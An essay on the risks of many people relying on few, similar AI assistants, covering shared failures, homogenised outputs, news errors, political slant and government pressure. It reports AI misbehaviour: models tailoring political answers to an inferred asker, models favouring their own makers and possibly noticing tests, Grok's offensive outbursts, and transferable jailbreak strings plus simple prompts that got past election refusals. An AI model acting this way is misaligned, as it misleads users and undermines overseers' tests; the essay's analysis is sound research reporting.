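Governments buy from the same suppliers as companies do. By May 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's hiring software, according to the 2026 study of pymetrics. People usually can't turn to a competing agency for benefits or taxes, so a faulty rule can affect everyone it applies to.

Under the Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, the Australian government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. The method was wrong for anyone whose earnings varied during the year, and the government eventually conceded that it had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. The scheme used simple arithmetic, so it is evidence about the danger of uniform decisions rather than about AI models, but a model that misread irregular incomes could do similar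 damage.

### Buying, selling and lending together

In finance, shared errors can harm the institutions themselves. Suppose one of ten banks uses a model that underestimates how often restaurants default. It charges restaurants too little interest and loses money, but the other nine banks are unaffected, and their higher rates are a hint that something is wrong. If all ten use that model, they all charge too little and take their losses at the same time.

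Trading adds a feedback loop. If many funds' models recommend selling on the same news, the sales push the price down, and the fall can force other funds to sell to limit their losses. Each fund may have checked that it could sell its holdings without moving the price much, but only by assuming that the others wouldn't be selling too.

Something like this happened before language models existed. In August 2007, funds that traded shares using similar statistical strategies lost a lot of money within a few days, while the overall market moved much less. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, which caused losses at funds with similar positions and made them sell too. They inferred this from the behaviour of a simulated strategy because the funds' trades were secret.

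The evidence on today's AI consists mostly of warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, and that trading models could make firms act alike in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked much of the data they needed.

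The firms' own reports are less alarming. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the uses they listed involved fully autonomous decisions. Human approval is a weaker safeguard, though, if the people approving trades consult the same AI assistants.

### Outages and shared security flaws

When an outage affects many users at once, the shared failure is visible without a statistical baseline. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, cut off many users of ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X. Cloudflare said that a database change had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system, and that its traffic-routing software failed when it tried to load the file. The worst disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery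 took nearly six.

Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, even though nothing was wrong with either model, because OpenAI and Anthropic relied on the same company to carry their traffic. This is a stronger reason to regulate critical suppliers than to worry about similar models.

A shared security flaw can be harder to notice than an outage because the systems seem to keep working. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). The same strings often worked on models from OpenAI and Google that the researchers could not inspect, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. Those models are now several generations old, but an attacker who finds a similar weakness in current models could refine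 an attack on a freely available model, then try it on every bank or agency whose system shares the flaw.

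## Sameness in the advice, text and news people receive

Many of the things people ask an assistant for, such as a wedding toast or an opinion of a novel, have many good answers, unlike a loan application, which is either approved or denied. If an assistant gives everyone much the same answer, what people write and read may become less varied, even if none of the answers is wrong. When people ask about news or voting, the answers can be both similar and wrong.

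### How a model narrows its answers

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The output of this *base model* varies roughly as the writing does. If 60% of a novel's reviews are favourable, about 60% of the reviews the model writes of that novel should be too. Developers then train the model on example requests and replies (*instruction tuning*). Usually they also have people compare pairs of replies, and train the model to be more likely to produce the kind those people prefer (*preference tuning*).

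Preference tuning can turn a mild preference into near-unanimity. If a standard version of it worked perfectly, the odds that the model gives one kind of reply rather than another would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/*β*)

Here *β* sets how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose raters choose a favourable review over a critical one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the training multiplies the model's odds of writing a favourable review by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to write favourable reviews 60% of the time now does so 99% of the time, although raters preferred the critical one 40% of the time. Real training doesn't match this calculation exactly, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

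The ratings may already favor a narrow range of text. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, according to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), and they can choose only among the replies they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), almost all the replies from one Llama model expressed the same broad set of values, so the recorded human preferences favored those values too.

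In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) gave an early demonstration with book reviews. They took ten reviews from the website Goodreads for each of 742 books and had five models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier then scored every review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table gives the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95.

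| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, a base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama-2 with instruction tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, which also had preference tuning | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Wu and colleagues tried to restore the variety by making the models' word choice more random and telling them to write as particular people. The best combination they report for Llama-2-chat still left 58.1% of books with almost entirely positive reviews. With much more randomness, the text often stopped making sense.

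On 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote programs that resembled one another far more than people's programs did, but the models' programs were also more than twice as likely to be correct and generally ran faster. A programmer who wants working code loses little from this sameness, unless the shared method has a security flaw.

### Whether tuning is to blame

Wu and colleagues mainly blame preference tuning, but their comparison can't isolate its effect. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it may have learned ChatGPT's cheerfulness without being trained on preference ratings itself.

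Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested models from two open families after each stage of tuning. A model's replies to the same open-ended request were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. They then tuned a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned time or used a river. When they asked the tuned model for a metaphor about time, its most common answer was still a river.

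Adding one example of a metaphor the model already tended to produce made that metaphor much more common, and it appeared in up to 92% of replies on some topics. Adding "time is a sandwich" once had no such effect, and the model began using it only after the researchers repeated it five to seven times. They conclude that tuning reveals and amplifies preferences a model has learned from human text. The formula above has a similar effect because it multiplies the base model's starting odds.

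Other researchers disagree about which stage of training causes the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which instruction tuning preserved variety but preference tuning destroyed it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the narrowing to tuning, by comparing tuned models with their base versions. The tuned models could describe how answers should be distributed but did not reproduce that distribution in their own answers. For example, such a model might correctly report that 60% of people would advise a friend to take a job, yet advise every user to take it.

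The disagreement matters for competition because a new company could tune its model differently but would probably inherit any preferences that come from shared web text.

### Different models, similar answers

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different company. One test is to list unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Another is to write a chain of up to twenty words, each suggested by the one before, and the last is to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers turned each set of answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and measured the distance between each pair of sets. A distance near 0 means the two sets have almost the same meaning.

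| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain. A user who sees only one answer therefore cannot notice the sameness.

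Models' answers were still more alike than people's when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers (distances of 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people), so similar phrasing does not explain the result. Five Llama models were barely more alike than the seven models from rival companies, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445. Urging the models to be bold and original, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised the distance on the unusual-uses test to 0.576, well below the human figure.

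*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of everyday requests, tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

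Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to the same requests, and compared the models' answers only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different ideas, but they share a topic, a format and some words. Depending on the method, 20% to 32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs from the same model in one of the original tests. Measured against this baseline, the sameness is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

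The most famous example from *Artificial Hivemind*, metaphors for time, is also the most favourable to its argument. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on twelve topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied. In newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of them compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so without human answers one can't tell whether the models are narrower than people or are just repeating a very popular human idea.

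*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's answers to 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Among 23 open-weight models, 245 of the 253 possible pairs gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense outside English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'. Models that translated better into a language also tended to give less varied answers in it, so the sameness could grow as models improve.

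This is the best comparison so far, but each request had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Shortening them hardly changed how similar one model's repeated answers were, but the researchers did not check this for answers from different models. They also tested no closed models, so results for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could differ.

Models' answers are also more alike than people's outside creative writing, but not on every measure. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models and people to rate emotions on a six-point scale. People's ratings were as spread out as if they had used about five of the points equally, and the models' as if they had used about three. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' answers about travel destinations. People used the most even range of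 words on two of three tasks, but they concentrated on a few favourites about as much as the average model did.

### Do people take the sameness over?

People who get ideas from the same AI model can produce more similar work, even when they are free to reject or rewrite its suggestions. For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some alone and some with the option of getting one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative, but the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than those written alone.

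The help benefits each writer, but readers get less variety. The experiment used only one model, so writers with different assistants might have differed more, though Wenger and Kenett's results suggest they still wouldn't have differed by much. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different providers still proposed digital and technological solutions.

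The sameness seems to come from the text the model contributes. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays with a base model, a tuned model or no help. Only the tuned model made the essays significantly more alike, and the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied.

A longer experiment is more concerning. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 61 students do creative tasks over seven days, some of them with ChatGPT, and tested them again after a month. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their gain in creativity when they lost access to it, but their ideas remained more alike. This suggests that people can learn an assistant's habits, though the study was small and needs repeating.

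Speech outside the laboratory has changed too. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of them may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Even if they had absorbed the words, that would not show that their opinions had become more alike.

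At least one large experiment found that seeing AI ideas can make a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people example ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Variety increased when AI ideas made up a large part of the examples, but the group's ideas were no better. These participants saw the AI's ideas alongside other people's, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers saw only the AI's. An assistant may therefore narrow a group's thinking mainly when it replaces other sources.

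### News answers

An assistant usually answers a question about current events by searching the web, reading a few of the results and writing a summary. Some publishers block AI companies and others sell them access, so the pages an assistant can read depend partly on business decisions. The Reuters Institute's figures suggest that people who read these summaries usually don't open the original story.

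The largest test of these summaries is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

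The headline figure makes false answers sound more common than they were, since sourcing problems were more common than factual ones. The test questions asked assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it creates extra chances to misattribute something. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for their audience. The assistants were improving, too. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

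The study measures how often each assistant failed, not how often they failed together. Gemini failed much more often than the others, so many of its problems were not shared, and a second assistant would often have done better. But most of the models failed together on the Arizona ballot deadline.

People who use the same assistant can also get different answers depending on the language they use. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but answered them in English.

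### Advice on how to vote

A test of chatbots' voting advice found both sameness and error, because the right answer should change with the voter. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters whose views matched the positions of particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Some smaller parties hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

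The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into two well-known camps and lost the distinctions between the many parties in between. The two favoured parties stand far apart, so this differs from a consistent lean to the left or right. A centrist voter who trusted the advice could have voted for a party she largely disagreed with. The authority did not measure how many people followed such advice, and it warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice.

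### What assistants replace

People sometimes need to get the same answer, because when answers to a factual question vary, usually some people get wrong ones. Everyone in a town should hear the same evacuation route, and every voter in a state should hear the same deadline, provided it is correct. A shared source can also correct a false belief in many people at once, as with the fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate.

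The sources that assistants replace were often just as uniform. A television bulletin gives millions of viewers the same words, and many newspapers print the same story from a news agency. A dominant search engine ranks much the same pages first for most people who type the same query. Dutch voters have long relied on a few online voting guides, each of which applies the same questionnaire and method to everyone. Personalised social media feeds vary more, but many people see that as a fault, because neighbours may no longer hear about the same events.

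Assistants differ from these sources in ways that could make sameness more harmful. An assistant usually gives one finished answer, rather than a search page's several links that may contradict one another, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this leaves users less reason to compare perspectives. A chatbot's answer also appears in a private conversation, so a shared error may go unnoticed for longer than an error in a news bulletin, which anyone can watch and complain about. The Dutch voting guides can publish their questions and let parties check their stated positions, whereas a chatbot's recommendation has no fixed method for a party to check.

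Few experiments compare assistants with what people used before. The European broadcasters did not mark human-written news summaries by the same rules, so there is no human figure to compare with their 45%. A fair test would give similar people the same questions, let some use an assistant and others a search engine or a news site, and compare how accurate and how varied their beliefs were.

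## Which political positions assistants take and who sets them

The Dutch chatbots favoured one party on the far right and one on the left, but tests on American politics usually find that assistants lean left. The size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on how researchers ask.

The research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms and told them not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, because a model that rates the Democrat slightly higher in every race will name the Democrat every time. Convovo queried the models through their APIs. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question,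 though Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, said that simple prompts got around this and produced mostly the same picks.

### Multiple-choice tests

Many researchers have tested models' political positions with questionnaires written for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three such questionnaires to six models, including the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. All six models leaned left on all three. On 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time. This rose to 75–82% on the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

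The researchers then asked 500 of the most partisan questions again, adding a line about who was asking. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. Part of this imbalance is a ceiling effect, since answers that already lean left have little room to move further left. But the models also seemed to default to a particular kind of asker when the prompt gave no information about who was asking. They usually described this person as a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they identified the Democratic answer as the one the person wanted to hear.

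Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that tests of models' political positions partly measure how much a model adapts its answers to the academic it assumes is asking. This weakens the claim that models have fixed left-wing positions. But someone who asked the same questions without mentioning their politics would still get the left-leaning answers.

Test format also affects models' scores. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran 300 variants of the Political Compass Test on eight open-weight models. Most leaned left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that further training shifted models' scores by similar amounts whether the training text was political or neutral. Reading neutral text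 such as mathematical formulae doesn't change people's politics, so the test may not measure the same thing in models as it does in people. But *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires, which makes the direction of the lean more trustworthy than the score.

The lean also appears outside the United States. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with German parties' positions, using the Wahl-O-Mat voting guide. The models, especially the larger ones, were closest to left-leaning parties. But a single score can hide differences between issues. Ghosh and colleagues note that the same model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

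### Open-ended questions and readers' ratings

Few people ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, so *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with 3,916 templates from real conversations to make about 2.5 million writing requests. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used a similar method on six chatbots before the 2026 Swedish election and found that all of them leaned towards the Democrats. GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote only in support of whatever proposal they were given. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, but Grok differed from them on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. All six generally complied when told to argue for or against something, so their leanings matter most when the user doesn't specify a stance.

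Another approach is to let readers judge. Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Readers perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they couldn't distinguish from neutral on average. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI were rated the second most left-leaning.

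That result from early 2025 is hard to reconcile with Grok's 92% for Republicans in 2026. The tests differ too much to show whether Grok changed, but Forum AI also found that Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right in 2026. Results from other tests conflict with this finding, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok as mixed.

Hall acknowledges that readers' ratings also have a weakness, since readers can see a true statement as partisan or a false one as neutral. The ratings are most useful for questions such as the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts but weigh values differently.

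The test closest to ordinary use found the least slant. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states question ChatGPT through their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's party, but only by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

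### The providers' own neutrality tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to angry liberal or conservative ones. An OpenAI model graded the answers. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than its predecessors, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code, so the figure is weak evidence about bias in political answers. The test left out web search, so it did not measure bias in the choice of sources.

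Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health policy, and checked whether a model handled both equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

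A model can do well on this test by writing two good essays on request and still lean to one side when a user asks an open question. Anthropic ran Claude with its usual instructions on political neutrality but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. A Claude model graded the answers, and although GPT-5's grades agreed with Claude's on 92% of pairs, two models can make the same errors. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful but avoided the request.

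### Where slant comes in

| Route | Who controls it | Could an outsider notice a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The provider, within the limits of what people have written | Only through the answers |
| Human ratings | The provider, which picks and instructs the raters, and the raters themselves | Only through the answers |
| Written rules of conduct | The provider | Yes, if it publishes them |
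| System instructions | The provider, or a business that builds on its model | Yes, if it publishes them; otherwise through the answers |
| Choice of sources | The provider, and publishers that block or license their pages | Often, because many answers show links |
| Refusals | The provider, sometimes under state orders | Yes, by repeating the same questions |

Human ratings may explain part of the left lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which base models leaned conservative and models tuned on human ratings leaned left. Those models are now several generations old. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found closed models more culturally progressive than open-weight ones, but the two groups differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

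Companies can use written rules to shape an assistant's political positions during training. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Another mentions respect for traditional values and institutions. In *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, The Decoder interprets this as a sign that the company is adapting to current political demands. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, though it regularly revises the list.

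System instructions, the standing instructions that accompany each question, are the quickest lever, because changing them needs no retraining.

The sources an assistant uses can tilt its answers. In Convovo's test, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. ChatGPT often drew on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, the last three of which have content deals with OpenAI. ChatGPT also searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

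One provider's slant can also reach other providers' answers through the sources they cite. xAI's model writes an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins the same sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

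Refusals are political if a provider applies them unevenly. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), the large providers variously respond to election questions by giving facts from a partner, answering neutrally, sending people elsewhere or declining. These practices can change quickly. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the voting-information group Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice before the midterms, but in none about a week after the election. ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers after the election, up from 2 of 576 before it. The new wording of the question may account for some of these changes, because the researchers asked after the election whom people *should have* voted for.

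The Princeton team noticed the change only because it had recruited people to run the same questions twice. Anyone relying on an older test could have missed it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) explains that a provider can replace the model behind a name or change how it delivers the model, and nothing in the old test result would show that it is out of date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under the same API name.

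Outsiders who notice a change in a model's answers may not be able to tell what caused it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded a sudden shift on 3 September 2024 in the answers of several Claude and GPT models without web access. Known updates didn't explain the shift. Rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may be how the study collected the answers.

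### Whether assistants protect their makers

Every provider has an interest in what its assistant says about the provider. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Other models scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. Finke and Casper preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

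The analysis adjusts for the fact that some companies' scandals are worse than others' and some models are more favorable to every company. For example, if other companies' models score 0.3 points lower on stories about xAI than on other stories, while xAI's own models score 0.3 points higher, the difference is 0.6 points, or 15% of the distance from 1 to 5. The study found roughly this difference for xAI.

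| Company | Favouritism towards itself (1 = the maximum) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁵), and the other three are compatible with no favouritism. The models that did the scoring showed no detectable bias towards their own makers. Differences in the models' training cutoffs didn't explain the results.

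An effect of 0.14 points would be too small to notice in any one conversation, but it could add up over many millions of them. The study also measures only how models differ, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. DeepSeek's model reasonably replied that a rival's accusation against DeepSeek was unproven, and other companies' models may have been too harsh.

At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 0.133 for V3.2 to 0.048 for V4 Pro. Companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Some replies from Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them, and 22% of their replies to stories about Anthropic questioned whether the story was true, against 9% for other stories. Some also warned users of the model's conflict of interest, which no other company's models did. The study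 included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. It tested the models through APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

Finke and Casper don't know why the favouritism exists. A company could train for it, or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. The model might also have developed the tendency on its own. Anthropic's published rules tell Claude to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through its own actions. A model may apply that rule too broadly, so the rule isn't clear evidence that Anthropic intended the favouritism.

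### Grok in 2025

The changes to Grok show how directly a company can intervene in its assistant's political answers. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed that someone had changed Grok's system instructions to exclude sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. He blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and xAI reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorized edit and started publishing the instructions.

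Publication didn't prevent the next failure in July, when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", according to a report cited in *PoliticsBench* (2026). A few days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, an instruction the company then removed. It is hard to believe that xAI wanted this result, but it had chosen to make Grok more willing to make politically incorrect claims.

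In another episode, a blogger found that Grok looked up Musk's posts on X before answering about Israel and Gaza. It may have done this without being instructed to. When Finke and Casper asked Grok 4.3 about this story, it called the behaviour "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed, and advised the user to change nothing.

### Direction by governments

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms national unity. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status in Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. The best of them, MiniMax M2, scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 6 in English, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both. These scores depend on what the test's makers count as a right answer. Blocked questions are clearer evidence of control. One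 service returned only an error message when asked "Is Taiwan a country?"

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a US House committee has accused DeepSeek of altering political content without telling users. The committee is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but the Taiwan results support part of its case. The control seems limited to a few topics, however. DeepSeek's profile on Swedish politics resembled Claude's and Gemini's, and American readers rated its answers as close to neutral. A test that covers only domestic issues could therefore miss state direction.

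The US government puts pressure on AI companies through its purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these standards into their contracts. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, but if a company adjusts its main model to win federal contracts, the change also affects that model's other users.

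Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that the order gave no guidance on how to measure bias or avoid censorship. A vague standard lets officials decide which answers count as biased, and gives companies a reason to avoid any answer that might be judged so. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were having to deal with the new purchasing rules and that complaints of bias had become a business risk. OpenAI and Anthropic published their neutrality tests within four months of the order, though neither named it as the reason.

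### Why it helps to have few providers

Three companies hold about 84% of the assistant market, so a government that wants to change what most users' assistants say needs to persuade only those three. To change what newspapers print, it has to pressure many editors, some of whom will refuse and publish the demand. An assistant company can comply by editing one set of instructions, without having to win over a newsroom, and the change reaches every user of its assistant at once. An owner who wants to promote his own views can do so in the same way.

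Fewer providers are also easier to monitor. Outsiders noticed Grok's changes quickly because so many people were using the same system. Competition also helps, since someone who dislikes Grok's politics can use ChatGPT. But most people use only one assistant, and switching doesn't help if a government has pressured all the companies.

### Intended and unintended slant

The best evidence that the common left lean is mostly unintended comes from xAI. Its owner, Elon Musk, had complained loudly about left-wing bias in other models, and the company promised a politically neutral Grok, yet readers in 2025 placed its models among the most left-leaning. If xAI couldn't easily avoid the lean, it probably comes from something the companies share, such as web text or similar ways of collecting ratings. However, Finke and Casper cite research by Buyl and colleagues that found models' ideology partly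 matches that of their creators. That match could also be unintended, if staff treat their own views as common sense when they write instructions for raters.

Some researchers question whether the lean is a fault. Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, argues that those who treat it as a risk are in effect arguing against training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. This defence is reasonable when a model rejects a falsehood or declines to insult a minority, but much less convincing on school vouchers, where honest and harmless people disagree. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that political neutrality has no clear definition, so there may be no neutral position to return to.

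A slanted answer affects the user in the same way whether or not the provider intended the slant, but intent affects whether testing can solve the problem. A provider that finds an accidental slant can publish the finding and try to correct it. A provider that wants the slant has reason to make it subtle, or to train a hidden loyalty into the model that ordinary tests would miss. Outsiders can seldom tell from the answers alone whether a slant is deliberate. The instructions to raters and the training records might show this, but the provider holds them, and Finke and Casper could only invite the companies to report how they shape what their models say about the companies themselves.

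## How far an assistant can move its users' opinions

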